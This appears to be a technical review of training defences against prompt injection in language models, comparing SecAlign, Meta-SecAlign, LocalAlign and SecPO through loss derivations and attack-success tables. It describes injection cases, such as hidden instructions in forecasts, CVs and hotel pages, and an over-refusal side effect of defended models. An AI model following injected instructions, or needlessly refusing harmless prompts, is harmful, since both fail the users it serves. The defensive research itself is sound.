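The trained model followed 36.2% of the injections in SEP when GPT-5 wrote the training responses, compared with 4.0% when the model wrote its own. GPT-5's answers were presumably at least as good, since it is the stronger model. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between GPT-5's responses and those the model would naturally give. Part of the training then changes how the model writes rather than which instruction it follows.

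The rejected response may be the bigger problem. When an attack succeeds, the model answers the injected instruction in its own words. Training lowers the probability of GPT-5's answer, which the model was unlikely to write anyway, but may leave the model's own answer fairly likely. GPT-5's general style matters less because it appears in both responses and so partly cancels out in the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues didn't test the effects of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

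Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained. Meta-SecAlign's responses are on-policy only at the start of training, because the model generates them once and they stay fixed as training continues.

The mismatch can't explain everything, because the responses from text-davinci-003 also came from a different model and led to an SEP ASR of only 3.4%. They reduced utility instead. SecAlign's original combination, with these responses and end-only injections, completed 6 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Changing only the positions or only the responses raised this to 15, and changing both raised it to 82. Varying the positions therefore helped much more when the responses were also changed, which the position shortcut doesn't explain. GPT-5's responses preserved most of the undefended model's utility but gave weaker security, so the quality of the responses and their similarity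 to the model's own may affect different things.

### Results against static attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on five models from 4 to 109 billion parameters. The table gives the results for three of them, before and after training.

| Model | AgentDojo utility | AlpacaFarm ASR | SEP ASR | InjecAgent ASR | AgentDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 95.7% → 0.5% | 99.7% → 4.0% | 53.8% → 0.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |
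| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 100% → 0% | 98.9% → 6.4% | 22.9% → 2.3% | 26.7% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 100% → 1.0% | 97.3% → 5.8% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 3.4% → 0.7% |

Each AlpacaFarm and SEP case was tested with six attack templates and counted as a success if any of them worked (ASR@6). SEP is the more demanding test because AlpacaFarm always uses the same injected instruction, to print a certain word. On SEP, SecAlign's ASR for the Llama model was 12.4%, three times that of Meta-SecAlign. Across eight utility benchmarks, Meta-SecAlign lowered the Llama model's score by at most 2.7 points.

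Static attacks rarely work in most independent tests, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the setup. *PISmith* (2026) reports low static ASRs for the 8B version on all 13 of its benchmarks. *Heads of Security* (2026) ran 100 InjecAgent cases with the model's native format for tool calls and found an ASR of 5% for the 70B version, compared with 16% for the undefended model. That is a threefold reduction, compared with a hundredfold reduction in the table.

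Part of the difference may come from a reminder that Chen and colleagues use in their main Llama tests on InjecAgent. They repeat the user's request after the data, which itself protects the model. Without the reminder, the undefended model's ASR rises from 53.8% to 86.0%, and Meta-SecAlign's from 0.5% to 2.1%. The results for Qwen3-4B differ even more. Gong and colleagues measured an InjecAgent ASR of 76.0% for the undefended model and 43.5% after Meta-SecAlign training, compared with 3.3% and 1.7% in the table.

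Chen and colleagues report in the SecPO paper that adaptive attacks, by contrast, succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attribute this partly to DPO's use of the undefended model as its reference.

### Unrelated attacker targets

In the omelette example, the preferred response is a recipe and the rejected one is about the history of yoga. As with "98" in the weather example, the model can reject the yoga answer simply because it doesn't fit the user's request. That won't help against an injection that asks for a different recipe.

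Gong and colleagues' criticism of small, hand-written target sets doesn't quite fit SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign, which draw their targets at random from a dataset of thousands of instructions. These targets are varied but seldom close to the preferred response, so adding more random pairs would do little to make the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart.

Some of Gong and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign and found a static ASR of 1.4% on AlpacaFarm, which resembles the training data. The ASR was 44% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and 45% on Qasper, which asks about long documents. They attribute the difference to attacker targets that are closer to the correct response, but the documents are also longer and the questions harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of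 the targets. However, one of the benchmarks on which *PISmith* found low static ASRs also uses HotpotQA, which suggests that the type of document doesn't fully explain the difference and that the choice of injected instruction matters too.

When a language model searched for attacks on the defended models in the StruQ paper, 68% of the injections it produced were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction. As a possible remedy, the paper suggested that developers could have a language model write injections to suit each task and train on those. The later SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign still drew injections at random.

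## Generating wrong responses close to the right one

Gong and colleagues' defence, LocalAlign, puts this suggestion into practice. It keeps Meta-SecAlign's preference pairs but has the model being defended write each injected instruction to suit the example, so that the wrong answer resembles the right one. The method therefore needs neither a stronger model nor a search over wordings.

### Building a near-target pair

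The developer starts with a warm-up, which is ordinary training with the Meta-SecAlign recipe of Chen and colleagues. The warmed-up model then helps to build one new pair from each training example. For the weather forecast, the steps are:

1. Give the warmed-up model the user's question and the forecast. Its answer, "True", becomes the preferred response.
2. Ask the model to write a new instruction for the same forecast, such as a question about whether it suggests rain.
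3. Give the warmed-up model the new instruction as if the user had asked it. Its answer, "False", becomes the rejected response.
4. Insert the new instruction into the forecast.

If $f_{\mathrm{warm}}$ is the warmed-up model and $w$ is the new instruction, the pair is

$$x=(u,\;d\oplus w),\qquad y_w=f_{\mathrm{warm}}(u,d),\qquad y_l=f_{\mathrm{warm}}(w,d)$$

Gong and colleagues leave the data $d$, here the forecast, out of the last term. The model needs the forecast to answer "False", and without it would probably output a request for the missing text. A developer who copies the method should therefore include $d$ in step 3.

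The final training uses DPO with extra weight on pairs that are hard for the model. It uses the warmed-up model as its reference instead of the undefended one, so this second round has to improve on a model that already resists simple injections.

The prompt for generating the new instruction sets six constraints. The instruction must belong to the same broad family of tasks as the user's, and the model must be able to carry it out on the same data, which keeps the two instructions close. It can't be so close that it only rewords the user's instruction, and it must call for a meaningfully different response. It must also be a single short, natural sentence that doesn't mention the labels for the prompt's own parts.

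These constraints encourage closeness but don't guarantee it, because the generator isn't given the correct response and the published algorithm doesn't compare the two answers afterwards. Suppose the generator writes a question asking whether the forecast suggests good weather for a picnic. The answer is "True" again, so the preferred and rejected responses are identical. The two terms of the DPO loss then cancel, so the loss is always 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the generator guessed, about half of its true-or-false pairs would be useless for this reason.

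With longer answers, the rejected response might be a slightly reworded version of the correct one, and training would then make a correct answer less likely. Gong and colleagues try to avoid this by banning rewordings of the instruction, but two different instructions can still have the same answer. Filtering out pairs with equivalent answers would take little compute.

The preferred response is the model's own answer, so it can also be wrong. If the day is cloudy and the model mistakenly outputs "True", the rejected "False" may be the right answer. A random target such as "98" is much less likely to be right, and here it is wrong either way. Near targets may therefore make the model's mistakes more harmful in training, though Gong and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

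### Why the rejected response has to answer an instruction

LocalAlign uses an injected instruction to produce the rejected response, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore real changes in the data. If the developer instead edited the forecast to predict rain and still rejected "False", training would penalise the model for a correct answer.

This requirement also limits what the method can teach. An attacker could write that the forecast has been updated to heavy rain, which is a false statement rather than an instruction. Geng and colleagues tested such attacks on questions about retrieved documents. The ASR was 81% without a defence and still 58% with SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe. To resist such an attack, the model would have to know that the statement is false, which LocalAlign's pairs don't teach.

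A direct answer can't represent an attack that adds something to the user's task instead of replacing it. Such attacks are common among those that get past strong defences. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on their own model in DTaP-Bench, and in 75 of them the model had also completed the user's task.

Gong and colleagues argue that requiring a direct answer preserves utility. This is plausible, but their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, report only attack success rate, so they don't show how the requirement affects utility.

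They also give a short formal argument for near targets. Suppose that on the tampered input $x$, the correct response is more likely than every other response within some distance $r$ of it:

$$\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) > \pi_\theta(t\mid x)\quad\text{for every } t\neq y_c \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}_u(t,y_c)\le r$$

Then no target within $r$ can beat the correct response, and if the most dangerous target always lies within $r$, no target anywhere can.

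The first conclusion restates the condition, so the argument depends on the assumption about the most dangerous target. The weak correlation between distance and likelihood gives that assumption little support. LocalAlign also trains on one target per example, not on every target within $r$, so the argument's objection to earlier defences applies to it too. The argument also assumes that the earlier defences' targets lie within $r$, even though the motivation for LocalAlign is that many of them, such as "98", are far away.

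### Results on unseen datasets

Gong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested them on six datasets not used for training. They tried five kinds of static attack on each and reported the ASR of the most successful one. The table shows this ASR without a defence, with Meta-SecAlign and with LocalAlign.

| Dataset | Llama: none | Llama: Meta-SecAlign | Llama: LocalAlign | Qwen: none | Qwen: Meta-SecAlign | Qwen: LocalAlign |
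|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| Qasper | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0% | 76.0% | 43.5% | 4.6% |
| SEP | 91.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| MMLU | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Open-Prompt | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.2% | 3.8% | 0% |

On Llama, gains are largest on HotpotQA and Qasper, where the attacker wants a specific wrong answer to the user's question. In one HotpotQA case, the attacker wants the model to say that a basketball player plays for the Los Angeles Lakers instead of the player's actual team. In one Qasper case, the attacker wants the model to say that a research paper uses the language model BERT, when the paper uses a different design. The injections in SEP are unrelated to the user's task, such as a question about what a group of crows is called, and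 Meta-SecAlign already blocked them.

This pattern fits the idea that Meta-SecAlign's weakness is near targets. Results from Geng and colleagues also support this. They tested SecAlign++ on HotpotQA and Qasper too, but used far targets such as phishing links and fake error messages. Their strongest template succeeded against SecAlign++ 0% of the time on HotpotQA and 1% on Qasper, compared with 33% and 28% against their undefended model. Long documents alone therefore don't seem to explain the 44% and 45% in the table. However, the two groups used different attacks, and Geng's were less effective even without a defence.

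Open-Prompt fits this pattern less well. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a CV to make the model answer "yes" when asked whether the applicant is qualified. This target is close to the right response, yet with Llama, Meta-SecAlign's ASR across the dataset was only 0.3%. If the example is typical, something besides distance from the right response must also affect which attacks work.

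The reported ASRs for HotpotQA and Qasper are all whole percentages, which suggests that each test had about 100 cases. If so, the 95% confidence intervals on Qasper are about 3% to 14% for LocalAlign's 7% and about 36% to 55% for Meta-SecAlign's 45%. The improvement on Llama is much too large to be due to chance. On Qwen, the fall from 4% to 2% would be a difference of two cases, and even the undefended model followed the injection only 11% of the time.

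The InjecAgent result depends more on the setup. Geng and colleagues measured an ASR of 29% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B and 1% for SecAlign++, which would leave LocalAlign almost nothing to improve. InjecAgent also doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a lower ASR could again come from an agent that does less.

### Which parts of the method matter

Gong and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the static attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the results with Meta-SecAlign alone. It leaves out SEP and Open-Prompt, where every reduced version had an ASR of 0%.

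| Version | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign alone | 44.0% | 45.0% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| LocalAlign without near targets | 24.0% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| LocalAlign without the extra weighting | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| LocalAlign without the warm-up | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Full LocalAlign | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |

The near targets matter most. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with the usual random targets, the attack success rate rose on all four datasets. On InjecAgent and MMLU it was higher than with Meta-SecAlign alone, so the near targets seem to account for the entire improvement on those two datasets.

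On the two question-answering datasets, the near targets account for only about half of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). The version without them still reduced the ASR from 44% to 24% on HotpotQA and from 45% to 27% on Qasper. That version has the extra weighting and a second round of training, and either could explain the reduction. A fairer baseline for LocalAlign would be Meta-SecAlign with a second round of ordinary training, which Gong and colleagues don't report.

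The warm-up matters least. The attack success rate on Qasper was 14% without it and 7% with it, a difference that could be chance with about 100 cases. Even 14% is less than a third of Meta-SecAlign's rate. Training on near targets therefore works fairly well without the warm-up, although the theory relies on it to make responses near the correct one more likely.

Gong and colleagues also removed the generation prompt's constraints one at a time.

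| Constraint removed | HotpotQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|
| Same family of tasks | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Can be carried out on the same data | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| Not a rewording | 21.0% | 23.0% |
| No mention of the prompt's labels | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| Meaningfully different response | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Short, natural sentence | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| None | 8.0% | 7.0% |

The two constraints that keep the injected instruction close to the user's have the largest effect. Without the requirement to stay in the same family of tasks, the attack success rate on both datasets was about as high as with random targets. This is the best evidence that closeness itself matters, not just having a language model write the instructions.

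But surprisingly, removing the ban on the prompt's own labels had nearly as large an effect. An injected sentence that mentions such a label would be easy to spot, so the model might learn less from it. Or ASRs may vary considerably between training runs, and the full version happened to have a good one. Several runs of each version would settle this, but Gong and colleagues report a single figure for each.

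On InjecAgent, removing any one of the constraints made little difference. The attack success rate stayed at or below 1.3%, compared with 21.5% for random targets. The gain on this benchmark may come from something all the generated instructions share, such as being written for the particular example, rather than from closeness itself.

### The cost in utility

Gong and colleagues describe LocalAlign's utility as comparable to the undefended model's. But the largest drop they report, less than two percentage points, is relative to Meta-SecAlign, which had already lost some utility. The table gives the scores without a defence, with Meta-SecAlign and with LocalAlign, in that order. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about things like length and format. BBH tests reasoning, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro use multiple-choice questions, and AlpacaEval2 compares answers to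 general requests.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.3% → 75.2% → 73.9% | 86.8% → 85.7% → 83.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.3% → 42.2% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 50.2% → 49.4% |
| MMLU | 68.2% → 67.5% → 65.7% | 72.6% → 72.1% → 72.1% |
| BBH | 71.6% → 71.0% → 71.4% | 76.6% → 77.7% → 75.7% |
| AlpacaEval2 | 85.9% → 85.6% → 84.2% | 90.2% → 90.3% → 89.6% |

With LocalAlign, Llama scored 6.4 points lower on IFEval than the undefended model, and Qwen scored 7.4 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Most of each drop was already present with Meta-SecAlign. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Llama lost 1.8 points and Qwen lost 2.5, which is 0.5 and 1.1 points more than with Meta-SecAlign. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the average scores, but it leaves out a noticeable drop in how well Llama follows the user's own instructions, a plausible side effect of training a model to ignore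 instructions in data.

The loss on MMLU-Pro may be specific to the small Qwen model or to the way Gong and colleagues trained it. When Chen and colleagues applied Meta-SecAlign to the larger Qwen3.6-27B, its MMLU-Pro score fell by only 0.9 points, from 84.8% to 83.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found no loss in the average over six benchmarks, but these didn't include IFEval.

Geng and colleagues report a much larger drop in utility for SecAlign++, which averages 58% compared with 74% for the undefended model. But this comparison probably mixes two base models. In one of their agent tests, they list SecAlign++ beside an undefended GPT-4o, so they seem to have used an existing SecAlign model throughout instead of training each baseline.

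This defence can also make a model ignore text that it should process, and standard benchmarks can miss this. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) counts how often a model executes an instruction in the data, ignores it, or processes it as ordinary text. SecAlign reduced the share of instructions that Llama-3.3-70B executed from 52.2% to 0.7%, but raised the share it ignored from 3.5% to 29.0%. A model that ignores instructions in a document it is translating, for example, would leave out sentences that the user wants translated.

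Li and colleagues found a related problem in fine-tuned defences and in separate attack detectors. Adding a single word common in attacks to a harmless prompt raised refusal rates by 40–50%. LocalAlign might do better because its injected instructions are natural sentences without such words, or worse because they look so much like legitimate parts of a task. Gong and colleagues' utility tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

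LocalAlign's tests don't include an agent benchmark either, so they wouldn't detect a collapse like SecAlign's on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign largely avoids that collapse, but LocalAlign's second round of training could cause it again.

### Replications and alternatives

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent replication of LocalAlign. Gong and colleagues tested it on one 8B and one 4B model, and nobody seems to have tested near-target training on the much larger models that companies use for agents.

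Chen and colleagues' search-trained Qwen3.6-27B also resists most close injections, so near-target generation is not the only way to defend against them. It might still take fewer resources than a search over wordings, or improve the defense when combined with one. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with each method and with both, then test all three versions on the same cases.

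Gong and colleagues suggest a variant that would bring LocalAlign closer to adversarial training. A separately trained generator could learn to write instructions that the current model fails to resist, and keep adapting as the model improves, whereas LocalAlign generates all its instructions before the final training starts. This would restore part of the inner maximisation, but the developer would have to train two models instead of one.

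## How the loss decides which pairs count

The model is nearly as likely to produce some generated attacker targets as the correct response, but would almost never produce others. The loss determines how much the model learns from each pair. Ordinary DPO already gives less weight to pairs that the model has learned to separate. LocalAlign changes this weighting by varying the coefficient $\beta$ from pair to pair, and SecPO does so by changing the input on which the reference model scores the two responses.

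### LocalAlign's margin-aware weighting

For each pair $i$, Gong and colleagues define the margin as the correct response's lead over the attacker target on the tampered input $x_i$:

$$m_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)$$

This margin is the quantity from the full inner problem with its sign reversed, so it is now negative when the attacker target is the more likely response. LocalAlign doesn't search for pairs with small margins, but it restores a little of the inner maximisation by giving them a larger coefficient when they come up in training. The margin is computed from the current model, so a pair's coefficient can change during training.

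The method compares each margin with the others in its batch, the group of 256 pairs that the model processes before each update:

$$z_i=\frac{\mu_B-m_i}{\sigma_B},\qquad \beta_i=\beta_0\exp(\lambda\tanh z_i)$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the batch. A pair with a smaller margin than average has a positive $z_i$. Because $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, an extreme margin can't produce an extreme coefficient. With the default base coefficient $\beta_0=0.1$ and strength $\lambda=1$, every coefficient lies between 0.037 and 0.272. Each pair's coefficient then replaces $\beta$ in that pair's DPO loss.

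In an invented example, a batch of four pairs has margins of 2, 10, 30 and 38, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 14.6.

| Margin | $z_i$ | $\tanh z_i$ | Coefficient $\beta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.181 |
| 30 | −0.69 | −0.60 | 0.055 |
| 38 | −1.24 | −0.84 | 0.043 |

The pair closest to failure gets more than five times the coefficient of the safest one. The coefficients depend only on the differences between margins within the batch, so adding 100 to every margin would not change them.

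Gong and colleagues use the margin as a proxy for the distance between the two responses, but response length distorts the margin and may also distort their correlation. A shorter attacker target tends to get a larger coefficient whether or not it is closer in meaning.

Pairs with identical responses, as in the picnic example, have a margin of exactly zero. The model learns nothing from them, but they still lower the batch average. Adding one such pair to the batch above would reduce the coefficient of the hardest useful pair from 0.233 to 0.206.

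### Results with and without the weighting

Gong and colleagues added the parts of the weighting one at a time and ran static attacks on each version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | HotpotQA ASR | Qasper ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 20% | 20% |
| Weighting by raw margins | 24% | 24% |
| Weighting by normalised margins | 19% | 27% |
| Normalised margins with $\tanh$ | 8% | 7% |

If each dataset has about 100 cases, the differences between the first three versions could easily be chance. Only the full version is clearly better than ordinary DPO, so the benefit on these two datasets seems to depend on $\tanh$. On InjecAgent, all the weighted versions had an ASR of 0.1% or less, but ordinary DPO was already down to 1.2%.

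Gong and colleagues' explanation is that extreme coefficients put too much emphasis on individual pairs. If the version without $\tanh$ is otherwise the same, a pair three standard deviations below the average margin gets a coefficient of 2.0, and a pair three above gets 0.005. That is a 400-fold range, compared with at most sevenfold in the full version. They also tried weighting each sample separately, but training consistently failed to converge.

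The experiment has one result per version and no adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show whether the weighting helps against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Does a larger coefficient push harder?

Gong and colleagues describe a larger coefficient as stronger alignment pressure. The DPO gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive makes it possible to check this. Let $h$ be the gain, meaning how much larger the correct response's lead is in the trained model than in the reference model. The strength of the push on a pair is then

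$$g=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

At the start $h$ is zero, so $g$ is $\beta/2$ and a larger coefficient does push harder. But as the gain grows, the second factor shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta$ is large. Gong and colleagues don't work out this trade-off. For the highest and lowest coefficients in the example batch, and for ordinary DPO, the formula gives:

| Gain $h$ | $\beta=0.233$ | $\beta=0.1$ (ordinary DPO) | $\beta=0.043$ |
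|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

At a gain of about 11, pairs with either LocalAlign coefficient get an equally strong push. At a gain of 20, a pair with the small coefficient gets nearly six times as strong a push as a pair with the large one.

The loss also falls to 0.05 at different gains, 13 with the large coefficient and 69 with the small one. Gong and colleagues want a stricter separation for hard pairs, but their loss becomes small after less improvement on those pairs.

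LocalAlign reduces the problem by recalculating the coefficients for every batch. A pair loses its large coefficient during training if its margin grows faster than the others'. The problem remains for pairs that have improved a lot but are still close to failure. For example, if a pair's margin rises by 20 to reach 2, the reference model's margin was −18, so it strongly preferred the attacker target. The trained model only just prefers the correct response, but the push is less than a fifth of what ordinary DPO would give.

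How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. In a short run, the early push may have the most effect, which favours LocalAlign's rule. But SecAlign training lowered the average log-probability of rejected responses to −300, so gains well above 20 are probably common by the end.

A developer who wants a stronger push throughout could leave $\beta$ at 0.1 and multiply the hard pair's whole loss by 2.33. At a gain of 20, the pair's push would then be about 13 times as strong as under LocalAlign. Comparing this version with LocalAlign would show whether hard pairs need more training or just earlier training.

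The formulas also don't specify whether the developer should treat the coefficient as a constant when computing the gradient. It should be a constant, because otherwise part of the gradient would push the margin of an already improved pair back down. For such a pair, a smaller margin raises the coefficient and so lowers the loss.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the coefficient in the opposite direction, lowering it for closely matched responses and raising it for responses that are easy to tell apart. On closely matched pairs from a dataset of human preferences, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced a small model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 33%. A higher value tended to help on pairs with a clear difference. Wu and colleagues call a low coefficient more assertive because it lets the model move further from the reference. Gong and colleagues mention β-DPO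 as related work but don't discuss why their own rule does the opposite.

These results don't show that LocalAlign's rule is wrong. Wu and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not resistance to attacks. They also use one coefficient for a whole batch, because separate coefficients could make training unstable. A shared coefficient can't be used to favour one pair in the batch over another, which is the main purpose of LocalAlign's coefficient.

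Their treatment of outliers may be more relevant. They suspect a wrong label when the model rates the rejected response far above the preferred one. They also filter out pairs with unusually high or low scores. LocalAlign gives its largest coefficients to pairs in which the rejected response is relatively likely, so it could amplify the harm from pairs whose rejected response is right.

### SecPO: scoring the reference on the clean input

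Chen and colleagues change the reference instead of the coefficient. Their argument starts from the objective behind DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reward $r$ is higher for better responses. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. When developers train on human preferences, penalizing this divergence keeps a useful model from changing too much. But in Meta-SecAlign, $x$ is the tampered input and the reference is the undefended model, which often follows the injection, so the penalty discourages the model from moving away from insecure behaviour.

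Chen and colleagues instead imagine an ideal reference, which they call an oracle. It has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{Security:}\quad \pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})=\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

$$\text{Utility:}\quad \pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})=\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

An injection makes no difference to the oracle's responses, and without an injection the oracle behaves exactly like the undefended model. Together, the conditions give

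$$\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})=\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

Nobody has such an oracle, but the right-hand side requires only the undefended model and the clean input. The developer has both, since the tampered input started out as the clean one. Putting this into the DPO loss gives the SecPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_w\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right)$$

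The only change from Meta-SecAlign's loss is that the reference model reads the clean input.

On the tampered page in the earlier hotel example, the undefended model gave the Hotel A response a log-probability of −40 and the Hotel C response −20. Suppose that on the clean page it gives them −10 and −60, so Hotel A leads by 50. The table shows how much weight each loss gives the pair at the same three stages as before.

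| Stage | Hotel A | Hotel C | DPO weight | SecPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Middle | −40 | −30 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Late | −30 | −50 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

By the last stage, DPO has almost stopped training on this pair. SecPO still gives it nearly the full weight, because Hotel A leads by only 20 on the tampered page, compared with 50 for the undefended model on the clean page. SecPO's weight falls to 0.5, the value at which DPO's weight starts, only when the lead reaches 50. DPO's loss can fall by half while the wrong response is still thousands of times as likely as the right one, and SecPO's weighting largely fixes this weakness.

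### The same direction with a different size

The reference model's scores don't change during training, so they affect only the weight on a pair. For a given model and pair, both losses push the preferred response up and the rejected response down in exactly the same direction. Chen and colleagues show that the sizes differ by the factor

$$\frac{1+e^{s}}{1+e^{\,s-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here $s$ is the value inside the brackets of the DPO loss, and $\Delta$ is how far the injection shifts the undefended model's preference towards the attacker target. In the hotel example, Hotel A's lead falls from 50 on the clean page to −20 on the tampered one, so $\Delta$ is 70. If an injection has no effect on the undefended model, $\Delta$ is zero and the two losses push equally hard.

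At the start of training $s$ is zero, and the factor can't exceed 2. By the last stage of the hotel example, the factor is 53. SecPO's main effect is therefore to keep training on a pair after DPO has nearly stopped. This changes the relative weights of the pairs, and so the direction of each update, whereas a higher learning rate would scale every pair's contribution equally.

This explains SecPO's advantage better than the oracle argument does. Chen and colleagues prove that their loss matches the oracle objective if preferences are noisy in a particular way, with the better response usually but not always winning. They acknowledge that their training pairs may not fit this assumption, since the labels are fixed and the correct response always wins. With fixed labels, both losses keep falling however large the correct response's lead becomes. The choice of reference then affects how quickly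 training slows down, but not its ultimate target.

LocalAlign may get some of the same benefit from its second round of training. The reference in that round is the warmed-up model, so every pair's gain goes back to zero and its weight to 0.5. This could partly explain why LocalAlign did better than Meta-SecAlign on HotpotQA and Qasper even with random targets.

### Results from changing only the loss

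Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same static pairs in the same order. The average log-probability of the insecure responses fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO. As with SecAlign's advantage over StruQ, this difference matters only if it carries over to other inputs. SecPO did not change the model much more than DPO did. The distance between the trained and original parameters was 1.33 with SecPO and 1.19 with DPO.

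They also compared the losses on Qwen3.6-27B without adversarial training. The attacks here are static.

| Benchmark | ASR with DPO | ASR with SecPO | Utility with DPO | Utility with SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| AgentDyn | 4.8% | 1.1% | 76.7% | 78.3% |

At these ASRs, the number of successful attacks fell from about 21 to 7 out of 949 on AgentDojo, and from about 27 to 6 out of 560 on AgentDyn. Both drops are too large to be explained by chance in the test cases, although another training run might give somewhat different numbers. Utility rose by four tasks on AgentDojo and one on AgentDyn, which shows only that the new loss did no visible harm.

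Chen and colleagues didn't run their adaptive search against this version. When they trained on injections found by search, replacing DPO with SecPO reduced adaptive ASRs by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. It is unknown how much the loss would help against adaptive attacks without training on those injections.

### Near and far targets under each loss

LocalAlign treats a pair as hard if the current model is close to choosing the attacker target. SecPO gives a pair more weight if the correct response's lead is far smaller than it was with the undefended model on the clean input. The two measures can rank near and far targets differently.

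In the weather example, "98" is an implausible answer to a true-or-false question even before training, while "False" is much less so. Suppose that "True" has the following leads over each of them:

| | Over "98" (far) | Over "False" (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, clean forecast | 20 | 3 |
| Undefended model, tampered forecast | −2 | −2 |
| Model in training, tampered forecast | 15 | 1 |

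LocalAlign would give the larger coefficient to "False", because a lead of 1 is smaller than a lead of 15. Ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would also give "False" more weight, 0.43 compared with 0.15 for "98". SecPO would give more weight to "98", 0.62 compared with 0.55 for "False". The model already rejects "98" by a wide margin, but SecPO weights it more because that margin is 5 short of the clean one, while the margin over "False" is only 2 short.

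These numbers are invented, and real ones may differ, but they suggest that a developer who combined LocalAlign's near targets with the SecPO loss could lose some of the emphasis on near targets. Chen and colleagues' results on close injections don't show whether this happens, because they don't report how a DPO model trained on the same searched injections handles close ones.

Chen and colleagues also observed that SecPO raises the weight of injections with a specific goal more than the weight of open-ended ones. An instruction to recommend Hotel C leaves few possible responses, so it makes the recorded one much more likely. An instruction to write a poem allows many responses. The model may be just as likely to obey it but write a different poem, so the recorded poem's probability rises less. A low weight may therefore mean that the developer recorded an unlikely response, not that the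 injection is harmless. LocalAlign's margin has the same weakness because it also depends on one recorded response.

### Scoring each token

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use the clean input in a similar way but do without preference pairs. The model in training writes a response to the tampered input, and a frozen copy of the undefended model then scores every token of that response as if it were answering the clean input. The training signal for token $z_t$ is

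$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\mathrm{inj}},z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the response prefix, the part of the response that comes before the token. Training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model recommends Hotel A and then adds an advertisement for Hotel C. The recommendation is about as likely on the clean page, so its tokens get a signal near zero. The advertisement would be very unlikely there, so its first tokens get a strongly negative signal. A preference pair labels the whole response as preferred or rejected, so both parts get the same label.

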